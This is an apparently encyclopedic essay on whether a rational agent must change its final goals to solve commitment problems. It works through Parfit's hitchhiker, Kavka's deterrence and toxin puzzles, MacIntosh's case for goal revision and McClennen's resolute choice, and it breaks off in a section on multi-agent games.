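# Must a Rational Agent Ever Change Its Goals to Solve a Commitment Problem?

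## The question and the cases that raise it

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain if others expected it to do something that its own goals will not favour when the time comes. A borrower does better if lenders expect repayment. A small country does better if a large neighbour expects it to resist invasion, even where resistance would be suicidal. A promise or threat is *credible* when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. But a lender or neighbour who knows the agent well may have good reason to expect the opposite. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, theorists of artificial intelligence have proposed several remedies. The most drastic proposal is that a rational agent in this position should change its *final goals*, the things it wants for their own sake. Philosophers also call these basic or intrinsic preferences, and AI writers use the term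 utility function.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are out of reach for an agent that cannot commit to an option when it prefers another. Andreou is responding to the suspicion that commitment is "either redundant or irrational": redundant if the agent already prefers the option it commits to, and irrational if it prefers a different one.

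The economist Thomas Schelling came to a similar idea through bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realizing in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, that a bargainer who can make a binding commitment can constrain an opponent, so that "weakness is often strength". *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) builds an account of threats on this idea. Schelling defines a threat as an assertion that one will do what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose.

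### Three cases

Much of the argument over goal change relies on three simple cases. Every number below is an outcome's score under the agent's original goal. This matters because some remedies would change that goal, and the agent might then score the same outcome quite differently.

The hitchhiker case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The agent stops the only other driver there and promises a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival because it cannot pay now. It cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or a tone of voice always gives it away, and it never does what it believes will be worse for itself. A night in the desert scores 0, a lift followed by payment scores 90, and a lift followed by a broken promise scores 100.

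The outcome follows from reasoning backward from the agent's last choice. If it got home, the agent would compare 90 with 100 and keep the money, since nothing it did then could undo the lift. The driver reads the agent, foresees the broken promise and drives on. The agent gets 0, though it would gladly have accepted 90. AI theorists know the case as Parfit's hitchhiker, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version in which the agent risks death rather than a bad night.

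Parfit argues that an agent which knows it never acts against its own interest cannot simply decide, out in the desert, to pay, even though making that decision would be good for it. Such an agent knows that it will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The argument does not require the driver to detect every lie. Suppose that a false promise goes undetected with probability *q*, and that the driver always believes a true one. The insincere agent can expect 100*q* and the agent that will really pay gets 90, so it is better to be the paying sort whenever the driver catches more than one lie in ten.

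Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes the deterrence case in a chapter first published in 1978. A nation sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival, and it fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. Yet if the rival struck anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation recognises conclusive moral reasons against it. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, simplifies the case to an agent that wants as little harm as possible to come to everyone. We can assign this agent payoffs of 100 if no attack comes, 40 if an attack comes and it does not retaliate, and 0 if an attack comes and it does.

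Again, the last choice determines the earlier one. After an attack, the agent gets 40 if it holds back and 0 if it retaliates, so it holds back. The rival foresees this and attacks, leaving the agent with 40. If the rival had expected retaliation, it would not have attacked, and the agent would have had 100. But threats can fail. If a real readiness to retaliate deters the rival with probability *p*, the agent's expected payoff is 100*p* with that readiness and a certain 40 without it. By the agent's original goal, the readiness is worth having if *p* is greater than 0.4.

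*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with neither a driver nor an enemy. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether the agent has the intention. If the agent has it, the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The agent is then free to change its mind.

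By tomorrow afternoon the money will have arrived or not, and drinking cannot change that, so the agent will not drink. The agent can work this out tonight. If it expects not to drink, it does not intend to drink, so the scanner detects no intention and the agent does not get the million. Planning to intend now and change one's mind after midnight does not help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink either. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, and that one can no more intend whatever one likes than believe whatever one likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry calls such situations "autonomous benefit cases", in which forming an intention benefits the agent but carrying it out does not.

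| Case | Result of choosing afresh at each step | Result if the commitment works | Cost of the act when the time comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | 0 | 90 | Paying the driver costs 10 |
| Deterrence | 40 | 100 | Retaliating costs 40 |
| Toxin | Nothing | A million dollars | Drinking costs a day's illness |

The cases differ in what the agent loses and when. The hitchhiker loses 10 every time the commitment works, whereas the agent who makes a deterrent threat loses 40 if it fails and nothing if it works. In the toxin case, the illness benefits no one, because the billionaire pays for the intention and does not care whether the agent drinks. This is why many people who would pay the driver balk at drinking the toxin.

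The agent's goals stay fixed in all of these cases, unlike in the problem Strotz (1955) described in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz's consumer gives extra weight to the near future, makes a spending plan today, and later wants a different plan, though nothing unforeseen has happened, because the extra weight has moved forward with the date. Strotz proved that a consumer who weights satisfactions by their distance in time is sure to keep to the plan only if they discount the future at a constant rate. The hitchhiker could meet that condition and still be left in the desert, because its difficulty comes from what the driver can foresee.

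### The ways out

Strotz also described two responses that have since become standard. One is *precommitment*, in which the agent uses a device outside its own will to remove some of its later options or attach a penalty to them. Schelling's examples include a driver who goes too fast to stop, a government that hands the power to punish to sadists, and a negotiator who arranges to look like a public coward if he backs down. In the hitchhiker case, a contract must penalize default by more than 10, so that keeping the money is worth less than 90. In the deterrence case, the penalty for holding fire must exceed 40. Precommitment changes the agent's situation but not its final goals. However, it requires a court, a machine or an accomplice, and Strotz thought that people use it less than they might because an uncertain future makes open options valuable.

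The other response, which Strotz called consistent planning, is now usually called *sophisticated choice*. The agent predicts its own later choices, discards every plan it would not carry out, and picks the best of what remains. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies this with subgame-perfect equilibrium in game theory, a set of strategies in which each choice is best from the point at which it is made. Sophisticated choice keeps an agent from fooling itself about what it will do, but by itself it does not help the hitchhiker, who correctly foresees that it will not pay and so gets 0. A sophisticated agent will sign a binding contract if someone offers one. Otherwise it will accept 0, 40 or an empty bank account, depending on the case, as the best it can get.

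*Resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed most fully, drops the assumption that the agent must choose afresh at each step. The agent adopts a plan for good reason and then follows it because it adopted that plan, even when it would choose differently if it decided afresh. A resolute hitchhiker promises, pays and gets 90 without a court to enforce the promise.

Another proposal, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), is that an agent should evaluate policies instead of single acts, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For the hitchhiker, the policy of paying after a lift yields 90 and the policy of not paying yields 0, so it picks the first and acts on it. Theories of this kind are called "updateless" because the agent selects the policy before taking account of what it has observed.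 The best known is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009. Unlike resolute choice, which requires an earlier plan to stick to, the policy view has the hitchhiker pay even if it made no plan in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the phrase "costless commitment" for a closely related theory, under which an agent facing an accurate predictor freely makes the choices it would have wished to bind itself to.

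That leaves *goal modification*, a change in what the agent wants for its own sake. Kavka starts from Schelling's devices, by which a defender who doubts its own willingness to retaliate can hand the decision to vengeful people or to an automatic machine. If it has neither, it can try to make its future self vengeful. Kavka did not think a good and rational agent could do this by willpower alone. It would have to start some causal process, such as a programme of re-education, and wait for its values to shift. According to MacIntosh, the idea of changing one's preferences for such reasons had appeared briefly in work by Amartya Sen (1974), Kavka (1978) and David Lewis (1984), and both Kavka and Lewis had rejected it as an account of what a rational agent would do in the deterrence case. MacIntosh took it up as a general solution in 1988.

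Making oneself irrational is a different remedy from changing one's goals. Parfit imagines a man who faces an armed robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. "I love my children. So please kill them," he says, and the robber's threats no longer work. The drug stops the man from acting on what he wants. An agent that changes its goals still acts on what it wants, and it reasons as well as before towards a different end.

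### What counts as a change of goal

The deterrence agent initially prefers no attack to an attack it does not answer, and prefers an unanswered attack to one it answers. If it modifies its goals, it still most prefers no attack, but once attacked it wants to retaliate. If it only plans to retaliate, its preferences stay the same, and it retaliates against them, or at least without consulting them.

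An agent might also have preferred all along to retaliate against an attack rather than leave it unanswered. Kavka mentions such an agent, who wants to punish grave wrongs whatever the harm to others. The payoffs of 100, 40 and 0 do not describe this agent, and it has no commitment problem, because retaliating after an attack serves its goal. Schelling would call its announcement a "warning" rather than a threat, because the agent would have every incentive to do as it says.

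All of these agents may launch after an attack, but a choice made beforehand might tell them apart. Suppose that the agent could secretly disable its missiles while the rival still believed they worked. An agent that still ranks retaliation last should want to do this, even if it is firmly resolved to retaliate as long as the missiles work, whereas an agent that wants retaliation for its own sake should refuse. The test assumes that preferences are more than a record of choices, as Andreou does in treating them as "subjective comparative evaluations" that choice may or may not reveal. Someone who infers preferences from behaviour alone will see a new preference wherever an agent sticks to a plan.

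MacIntosh adds two complications. First, an agent can have instrumental reasons for acquiring a preference that is not itself instrumental. To prevent harm, it comes to want retaliation for its own sake, and it still wants retaliation after the preference has failed to prevent anything. Second, someone might say that the agent had the retaliatory preference from birth but that it was inactive until circumstances triggered it. MacIntosh doubts that a preference active only under certain conditions differs from one that the agent has only under those conditions. This seems right for a disposition that nobody could detect beforehand, but it is less convincing where the agent's earlier choices, such as those about the missiles, would already have revealed the disposition.

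### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that an agent *must* change its goals to solve a commitment problem can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that an agent must change its goals may mean that no other way leads to the better outcome. Whether that is true depends on what else is available. It is plainly false where a court will enforce the hitchhiker's promise. Kavka's toxin contract leaves fewer alternatives because it excludes hired killers, hypnotists and convenient forgetting, but a deliberate programme of re-education looks like another gimmick of the kind it excludes. If so, engineered goal change is nearly as hard as precommitment in the case where precommitment is hardest, and the answer depends on whether an agent can be resolute or act on a policy.

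The claim may instead concern the agent's psychology or design. Parfit's traveller knows that it is never self-denying, so it cannot decide to pay. It stays in the desert unless its motives change or somebody supplies an enforceable contract. The same would hold for a machine built to take whichever action scores highest at each step. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* treats the psychological feasibility of resolute choice as its fundamental problem, and a creature that could not choose resolutely might be able to get 90 only by changing its goals. That would not show that rational agents in general have the same limit.

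The claim may instead be that rationality requires the change. Parfit examines a theory on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. On that theory, someone who knows that different motives would serve him better, and who can bring them about, is irrational if he does not do so. This requirement can hold even where other means exist. If drawing up a contract would leave the hitchhiker 20 worse off and changing his motives would leave him 5 worse off, the theory favours changing his motives. The requirement can also fail to hold where goal change is the only means, for example if the re-education needed to gain 90 would do 95 worth of damage to the rest of the agent's life.

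Even where the requirement holds, it covers only acquiring a motive, and Parfit thinks it may not be rational to act on that motive afterwards. The man who took the drug was rational to take it, but what he did under its influence was still crazy. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". MacIntosh thinks an agent that has really changed its goals is not irrational in this way, because when it retaliates it is doing what it now most prefers.

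## The case for changing one's goals

MacIntosh accepts the orthodox theory of rational choice, under which a rational agent takes the option that best serves the goals it has when it chooses. He argues that in a commitment problem this rule requires the agent to acquire different goals.

In the deterrence case, the rival will expect retaliation only if the agent really would retaliate. A rational agent would retaliate only if doing so best served its goals at that moment, and retaliating is the worst option by its present goals. A rational agent can therefore deter the rival only if its goals will have changed by the time of an attack. Deterrence serves its present goals, so changing them now does too. The agent follows the orthodox rule twice. It applies the rule to its old goals when it adopts the new ones, and to the new goals if it has to retaliate.

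The case depends on the claim that only new goals can solve the commitment problem. A resolution to retaliate doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes, so an agent that carried it out would be choosing the outcome it ranked last. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, makes a related objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who held in the 1980s that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. A disposition to retaliate serves the agent's ends before the attack but not after it, so by the same standard that justified adopting the disposition, the agent should now drop it. A new final preference for retaliation still meets that standard after the attack, because retaliation is then one of the agent's ends. MacIntosh objects similarly to McClennen's resolutions. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent may sometimes act against its current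 ranking will reject the argument at this step.

The usual reasons for preferring something are that it is objectively good, that it is of a kind one already likes, or that it helps bring about something one already wants. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, illustrates the last two with a Fellini fan who comes to want to see another of his films and a student who wants good grades to get into graduate school. MacIntosh's proposal adds a fourth reason, that the preference itself may be useful, whatever its object is like. In the deterrence case, the agent sees nothing good in retaliation but gains from wanting to retaliate.

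### Why the new preference does not lapse

One objection is that the agent should drop its retaliatory preference once the rival has attacked. The agent adopted the preference to prevent harm, and after an attack the preference can only cause more, so the agent should lose it just as the student loses interest in grades once graduate school has admitted her. But if the agent would do this, the rival will foresee it and attack.

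MacIntosh answers that an agent can have an instrumental reason for a preference that is not itself instrumental. Someone has an instrumental preference for a thing if they want it only because it can bring about something else, and only for as long as it can, as with the student's interest in grades. In MacIntosh's everyday example, a teenager longs for acceptance and learns that others will accept him only if he stops caring what they think. If he manages to stop, he does not start caring again whenever the others turn out to be unfriendly. His indifference began as a way to win them over, but it is no longer a means to anything.

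The deterrence agent is in the same position after an attack. It would need a reason to drop its preference for retaliating, and its reasons now come from a ranking that puts retaliating above holding back. MacIntosh describes the one sort of circumstance in which it should change its preference again. Suppose someone with a paternal concern for the agent's character stops it from retaliating, but promises to retaliate on its behalf if it goes back to wanting peace. The agent should then go back to wanting peace, because doing so would bring about the retaliation it wants.

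The payoffs from the deterrence case show how small the change in goals can be. Suppose the agent comes to count failing to answer an attack as a loss of 41.

| Outcome | Score under the original goal | Score under the revised goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 40 | −1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | 0 | 0 |

After an attack, the revised agent compares −1 with 0 and launches. The arithmetic is the same as for a precommitment penalty, which also had to exceed 40, but the motive comes from the agent's own goals rather than from a court or machine. Similarly, a dislike of cheating the driver worth 11 would make the hitchhiker pay, since it lowers the value of breaking the promise from 100 to 89, below the 90 for paying.

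The agent has to use its original scores to decide whether to make the change. Otherwise any agent could "gain" by adopting a goal under which every outcome scores a million. By the original scores, the change is worth making, as before, if the chance *p* of deterring the rival is greater than 0.4.

In MacIntosh's own calculation, retaliating would cause 50 harms, so he values refraining at 50. The retaliatory preference has a 0.99 chance of preventing 100 harms and a 0.01 chance of ending in 100 harms. MacIntosh puts its expected value at 97.9, but his figures give 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98. The error doesn't matter, because both numbers are well above 50. More awkwardly, the calculation compares values from two different times. Refraining avoids 50 harms only if an attack has already come, whereas 98 is the expected value before anyone knows whether one will come. The scores in the table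 avoid this problem. With *p* at 0.99, the new goal is worth 99 beforehand and the old goal 40, so his conclusion stands.

MacIntosh accepts that an agent that hates harm has a reason not to want retaliation, since retaliation is harmful. But the agent dislikes retaliating only because of the harm, so if wanting to retaliate can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes, the agent's dislike of harm gives it more reason to want to retaliate than not to.

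### The smallest revision

An agent that needs to want retaliation could come to want it too much. If it scored an attack followed by retaliation at 150, it would prefer war to peace, and would provoke anyone it could instead of deterring them. MacIntosh's rule is that the agent should make "the minimum mutilation required", acquiring goals that require the same conduct as the old ones in every situation except the one that created the problem. Agents tend to bring about what they want, so a goal is usually best served if the agent keeps it. Judged by the old goals, then, a revision should sacrifice as little of that advantage as possible.

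The deterrence agent should therefore go on hating harm, with an exception for retaliation. An exception for all retaliation is too broad, because the agent would want to retaliate even after learning that the rival had locked itself into attacking and that no threat could have stopped it. MacIntosh narrows the new preference to attackers whom a readiness to retaliate would have deterred. He uses "deterred" to mean only "made less likely to attack", so an attack does not prove that the attacker could not have been deterred.

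The narrower preference does better by the original scores. Suppose one rival in ten would attack regardless and a real readiness to retaliate stops all the others. Wanting to retaliate against every attacker is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Wanting to retaliate only against deterrable rivals is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, provided the agent can tell in time which sort of rival it faces. MacIntosh also stipulates that the rival cannot choose which sort it is. Otherwise the exception for undeterrable rivals would be dangerous, because a rival could escape retaliation by deliberately making itself undeterrable.

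Under this rule, the agent in the toxin case should go on avoiding all nausea except the kind that it had to commit itself to in order to get a million dollars. This looks arbitrary, since the nausea feels the same either way. MacIntosh replies that the agent's attitudes are to whole packages, and that a day's illness preceded by a certain intention and reward is a different package from a day's illness alone. The agent could always tell the two apart but previously did not care about the difference. Now it cares consistently, so if the billionaire makes the same offer next week, it will want to drink again.

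### Kavka's charge of corruption

Kavka accepts that the deterrence agent may have conclusive reasons to make itself willing to retaliate, but he thinks it would corrupt itself by doing so. It would come to attach "grossly mistaken weights" to certain reasons, for example by preferring retribution to the vital interests of innocent people. By putting itself through re-education, it would also be treating itself as an object for outside influences to mould, like a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping that the other students' habits will rub off. Kavka notes that our sympathies are divided. We suspect that someone who refuses to attempt the change cares too much about their own purity, and we wonder how good someone who changes easily was to begin with. We may most admire someone who sincerely tries and fails.

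MacIntosh concedes that some kinds of "corruption" would damage an agent's reason. The agent might make itself act against its own preferences, or it might add an urge to retaliate to a set of preferences that still forbid retaliation on balance. But an agent might instead revise its whole preference ranking and keep its beliefs accurate. It would then know exactly what retaliation will do, and would retaliate because it now most prefers to. To call this agent irrational, Kavka needs a standard that the agent fails to meet. The only candidate MacIntosh finds is the old ranking, and replacing that ranking was the best choice according to the ranking itself.

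This reply succeeds against the charge of irrationality, at least if rationality is a matter of serving whatever ends one has. Kavka's own later discussion supports it. He describes someone who wants to see offenders suffer and is indifferent to the bystanders, and says that on the usual instrumental view such a person retaliates rationally, though immorally. An agent that has changed its goals thoroughly enough has become roughly this kind of person. The same point answers an example that Kavka uses against Gauthier, in which an eccentric billionaire gives fortunes to people who have some irrational trait. The fortunes make the trait worth acquiring, but they don't make it, or the acts that flow from it, rational. MacIntosh can accept this, because he says that retaliation is rational because the agent now prefers it, not because acquiring the preference was beneficial.

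The moral charge is harder to answer. MacIntosh points out that an agent that cared above all about keeping its virtue would have no commitment problem, since acquiring the vengeful preference would not serve its goals. That is true, but it means his argument does not apply to such agents. He also proposes that a moral agent is one that begins with good values and reasons correctly from them, so the agent remains good after the change. This seems too generous, since someone who reasoned faultlessly from good values to wanting to kill millions of innocent people would still count as virtuous. Kavka can approve of the reasoning and still condemn the desire it produces.

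Kavka and MacIntosh also disagree about how the change could come about. Kavka thinks the agent must arrange it from outside, because by its present standards retaliation is not worth preferring, and noticing the advantages of preferring it does not alter that. MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational agent would change directly, just as a person who sees rain revises many beliefs about the day and picks up an umbrella. He also gives the example of someone who hates certain people for a theft and stops hating them on discovering that they never stole anything. This example does not show that usefulness alone can produce a preference, because that person learns something new about the people, while the deterrence agent learns nothing new about retaliation except that wanting it would be useful.

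MacIntosh has a fallback that does not require the agent to change its goals directly. If only re-education or a pill will work, the agent can weigh the treatment's disutility against the gain. With *p* at 0.99, a treatment with a disutility of up to 59 on the original scale would still leave the agent with more than 40. MacIntosh says that people whom no treatment could change are not ideally rational but have an excuse, and that they would be foolish to sign a contract for a house in expectation of the toxin money. The fallback saves the claim that goal change can be worth arranging, but not the stronger claim that a rational mind simply changes its goals when it sees the advantage. He needs the stronger claim in the toxin case because the contract there rules out outside aids.

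Frederick Kroon thinks a deterrer needs neither kind of change. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), he argues that a rational person who vividly imagines the destruction of her country will desire revenge, and that from within this imagined situation she will choose to retaliate. Her enemies know that people are like this, so she can keep her weapons ready and rely on their knowledge, even though her goals have not changed and she recognises that actually launching would be irrational. Kroon admits that the bravado people feel while watching violent films is a poor guide to what they would do. His account may fit human leaders better than MacIntosh's does, but it is little use to an agent that reliably does what its goals favour. It also does not help the hitchhiker, because anger would not lead him to pay the driver.

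### Reasons for wanting a thing and reasons for the thing

The dispute over direct change reflects a more general worry. If preferring retaliation would be useful, that seems to be a reason to want the preference, or to take steps to get it, but not a reason to prefer retaliation. Philosophers often call such a benefit the wrong kind of reason for an attitude, and the standard comparison is with belief. A large bribe for believing that the earth is flat gives someone a motive to acquire the belief, but it is not evidence that the earth is flat.

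MacIntosh agrees that beliefs should be based on evidence and that someone who believes something for money violates that standard. But he thinks final preferences have no equivalent of evidence, so an agent can change them because the change is useful without violating any standard. He also makes the stronger claim that, in a commitment problem, an argument that it is preferable to prefer something is itself an argument that the thing is preferable. This stronger claim assumes the point in dispute, but the weaker one is enough for his purposes if the agent can arrange to change its preferences, and it is plausible if value depends wholly on what agents happen to want.

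It is much less plausible if some outcomes are good or bad whatever anyone wants. The agent could then see that retaliation would be bad, and seeing this would count against the preference for it much as evidence counts against a belief. MacIntosh suggests that even then the agent's strong preference for deterring is evidence that retaliation is better, all things considered. This reply fails for the same reason as the bribe. The benefits of wanting to retaliate are not evidence of what retaliating would be like after deterrence had failed.

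MacIntosh does better with an objection that Kavka raised when refereeing his paper. Kavka asked why it should matter to anyone whether a preference is satisfied if its only justification is an earlier preference, which may in turn be justified only by a still earlier one. MacIntosh answers that if someone has a final preference for something, it already matters to them. A person born with a taste for chocolate has a reason to buy some without first having to justify the taste. A chain of preferences can begin with ones that nobody has justified, and a later preference can matter to the person who has it as much as an earlier one did.

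### Getting what one no longer wants

On MacIntosh's test, an agent's goals are rational only if no other set of goals would be more likely to bring about what the present ones aim at. In his example, you want as many of his marbles as you can get, and he is tired of guarding them. He will give you five if you come to want exactly five, and none otherwise. Since you now want as many marbles as possible, you should change your goal, and you will be content afterwards. Now suppose that he will give you five only if you come to hate marbles. By the same reasoning you should change, and he will then force on you five marbles that you would rather not have. You may seem to have gained nothing, since you no longer want the marbles, but the change achieves more of what you wanted when you made it.

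The second offer makes the reasoning look absurd, because the agent is arranging its own frustration. MacIntosh replies that the agent will be frustrated by the standard of preferences it does not yet have, and that it must choose by the ones it has. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, he distinguishes satisfying a preference, which requires only that the thing wanted comes about, from getting utility, which he says also requires that one still wants the thing when it does. People who make a will or buy life insurance aim for satisfaction rather than utility, since they want their families to be secure after they die and know they will not be there to enjoy it.

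The distinction works well for the deterrence agent, which wants less harm in the world, not the pleasure of thinking about that reduction. It works badly for someone who wants both to have marbles and to enjoy them, and MacIntosh accepts that such a person should refuse the second offer. The rule of smallest revision keeps such cases rare. For example, a hitchhiker whose only new dislike is cheating its rescuer will still be glad to be home.

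### Lewis and Gauthier

David Lewis rejected goal change in a footnote to *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it, and he sees no contradiction, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. He then considers the objection that implanting an intention would mean implanting a desire to carry it out. Fulfilling the intention would then serve a desire the agent had, so it might be rational after all. Lewis answers that if the implanted desire does not cohere with the agent's other desires, acting on it is rational "only in a minimal sense", because it does not serve the agent's system of desires as a whole.

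MacIntosh responds that the agent should change its ranking so that retaliation comes first after an attack, rather than add a wish for revenge to a ranking that still puts peace first in that case. This answers Lewis's objection as Lewis states it, because the revised scores of 100, 0 and −1 are consistent, and an agent that acts on them is not overriding any stronger desire.

This answer still conflicts somewhat with the rule of smallest revision. The rule leaves the agent hating harm as before in all but one situation, and the smaller that exception, the more it resembles the isolated desire that Lewis had in mind. The small revision is coherent if coherence requires only a ranking without contradictions, but its coherence is doubtful if an agent's desires must support and make sense of one another, because the agent loves peace and yet wants a massacre in one situation. Lewis may not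 have wanted to insist on the stricter reading. Kroon reports that Lewis said in conversation that he clearly counted deterrers as irrational only if the standard for full rationality was very high, perhaps inappropriately so.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) suggests an objection to changing one's goals, which is that it solves the wrong problem. The paper imagines a farmer whose crops will be ready a week before a neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the first harvest only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help with the second, but the farmer is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, and will gain nothing by keeping the assurance. Gauthier dismisses as "a dodge" any attempt to alter the situation so that returning the help would benefit the farmer. It would almost certainly leave the farmer worse off than simply giving the assurance would. It would also leave untouched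 what Gauthier regards as the real mistake, taking every reason for acting directly from one's aim even where doing so defeats the aim. He is writing about changes to the farmer's circumstances, but the same objection would apply to a treatment that made the farmer love keeping promises.

Giving a sincere assurance demands less than changing one's goals only if the farmer can give it without changing goals. Gauthier himself insists that a farmer who expects to have no sufficient reason to return the help cannot sincerely promise to return it. He argues that the farmer can have such a reason without wanting anything new, because helping belongs to the best course of action that the farmer could have chosen as a whole. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, still denies this. He holds that the farmer's counterpart in his own example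 must first come to care more about keeping promises than about its original goals.

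## The case for resolute choice

MacIntosh's argument depends on the premise that a rational agent never acts against its current ranking of the outcomes it can still reach. Edward McClennen rejected that premise in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and in later papers. He agrees that an agent should judge plans by their consequences, but denies that it should judge them again at every step.

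McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, finds two principles behind the usual view. The first is that an agent should choose according to its preferences among outcomes. The second, which he calls *separability*, is that at any point in a sequence of choices the agent should do what it would do if it were facing the remaining options for the first time. A hitchhiker who has reached home can pay the driver and have 90 or keep the money and have 100. The first principle alone does not settle whether to pay, because promising and then paying also has the best outcome of any plan the driver would have gone along with. Only separability makes the events in the desert irrelevant, so that the hitchhiker has just 90 and 100 to compare.

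A resolute chooser gives up separability. At each step it judges options by whether they fit the plan it adopted, not by which now leads to the best result. A sophisticated chooser also does what it planned to do, but only because it limits itself to plans it predicts it will follow.

McClennen holds that a plan binds an agent only if the agent adopted it because of its expected outcome and events have gone as expected. A hitchhiker who arrives home to find that their bank has failed may therefore reconsider. McClennen also allows that agents who doubt their own capacity for rational choice have less reason to be resolute.

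### The pragmatic argument

The case for resolute choice is that it serves the agent's own goals better than precommitment does. Precommitment costs money, takes away freedom and leaves the agent unable to adapt. Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, could have done nothing if his crew had mutinied. If a binding contract costs 20, a sophisticated hitchhiker who signs one ends up with 70, while a resolute hitchhiker needs no contract and ends up with 90.

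McClennen points out that decision theorists already accept arguments of this form. They criticise the *myopic* chooser, which adopts plans without foreseeing that it will abandon them, because a dealer can lead it through a series of attractive trades to a sure loss. If doing badly by one's own goals counts against myopia, it should count against sophistication too. Only its disposition to choose afresh keeps the sophisticated hitchhiker in the desert, so it has a reason to change that disposition. McClennen concludes that advice about precommitment is meant for people who are not fully rational.

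McClennen considers two defences of separability. Some theorists regard it as a requirement of consistency, but he notes that after forty years of debate many people have the opposite intuition. Others argue that only the preferences an agent has when it acts can move it to act, since there is no action at a distance. McClennen thinks this would be a serious objection if he had to assume that resolute agents just happen to like keeping to plans. He holds that they choose "as if they valued carrying through on plans", but do so to further the projects they already had. Defenders of sophisticated choice doubt that a reason for adopting a plan can still be a reason once the plan has had its intended effect.

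### What the later self stands to gain

A plan might serve the agent's earlier self at the expense of its later self, and McClennen does not want resoluteness to work this way. He borrows the economist Menahem Yaari's idea of treating a person's successive selves as players in a game, who can all end up worse off by choosing separately. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* gives the resulting condition from McClennen's book, which is that we can expect an agent to carry out a resolute plan if failing to be resolute would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off.

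The hitchhiker meets this condition. In the desert it expects 90 instead of 0, and at home it has 90 where a sophisticated agent would have 0. It would prefer 100, but no plan it could sincerely offer the driver leads to that outcome. The toxin drinker also gains at both times, since a million dollars and a day's illness together are better than neither.

The deterrence agent is different because resoluteness can leave its later self worse off. If the threat has a 0.99 chance of working, the earlier self expects 99 instead of 40. But after an attack, the self that must retaliate gets 0, whereas a sophisticated agent would have had 40. On a strict reading of McClennen's condition, the agent therefore has no grounds for carrying out a threat that has failed.

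### How a decision can give a reason

Even where both selves gain, it is unclear how a past decision can justify a present act. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a modern Ulysses walking home past his favourite bar, the Sirens. He wants dinner and an early night, but expects to prefer beer once his friends call out. Jon Elster thinks nobody can choose against their preferences, so on his view Ulysses should take another street. Verbeek objects that the decision then has no force of its own, because only the detour keeps Ulysses out of the bar. Scott Shapiro gives the decision more force by holding that a genuine decision removes the other options. But this explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, not why he should not.

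Verbeek follows Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which a decision rules out further deliberation about certain options unless new information turns up. An agent can have reasons for making a decision that no longer hold when it is time to act. Ulysses has such a reason, because he distrusts the judgement he will make outside the bar. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls revolting, and expects to change his mind, has no similar reason to vow lifelong chastity, since his later judgement may well be sound.

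This account fits temptation better than commitment problems, because the hitchhiker does not expect to misjudge anything on arriving home. It knows in the desert that keeping the money would be worth 10 more, and it decides in advance whether to pay only because the driver can foresee what it will do.

Andreou defends resolute choice without relying on distrust. Some philosophers defend resoluteness by arguing that it can be rational not to reconsider. Others judge ways of deliberating by their benefits and approve whatever acts a beneficial one recommends. This second approach seems to give conflicting verdicts, because a good way of deliberating can recommend a bad act.

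Andreou traces the conflict between rational procedures and rational acts to an inconsistency in how we evaluate them. What an agent does at a given moment is usually part of a longer action, so a hitchhiker handing over money is also completing an exchange that began in the desert. Andreou argues that our verdicts will agree if we judge both procedures and acts as wholes, or judge both as they unfold through time. This removes one objection to resolute choice, but a sophisticated chooser can be just as consistent by judging both as they unfold, so we still need the pragmatic argument to decide between resolute and sophisticated choice.

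### Resolute choice among several agents

McClennen extends his theory to games between agents who know each other to be rational. In one game, player A can take a safe option that gives both players 3, or rely on B. If B cooperates, A chooses between an option that gives each player 4 and an exploitative one that gives A 5 and B 1. If B protects itself, A's best reply gives them 2 each. A sophisticated A would exploit B's cooperation, so B would protect itself. Foreseeing this, A takes the safe 3. B would cooperate if it could count on A, and McClennen infers that A's conflict is with its own future self. A resolute A would keep to a plan not to exploit B, so B would cooperate and both would get 4.

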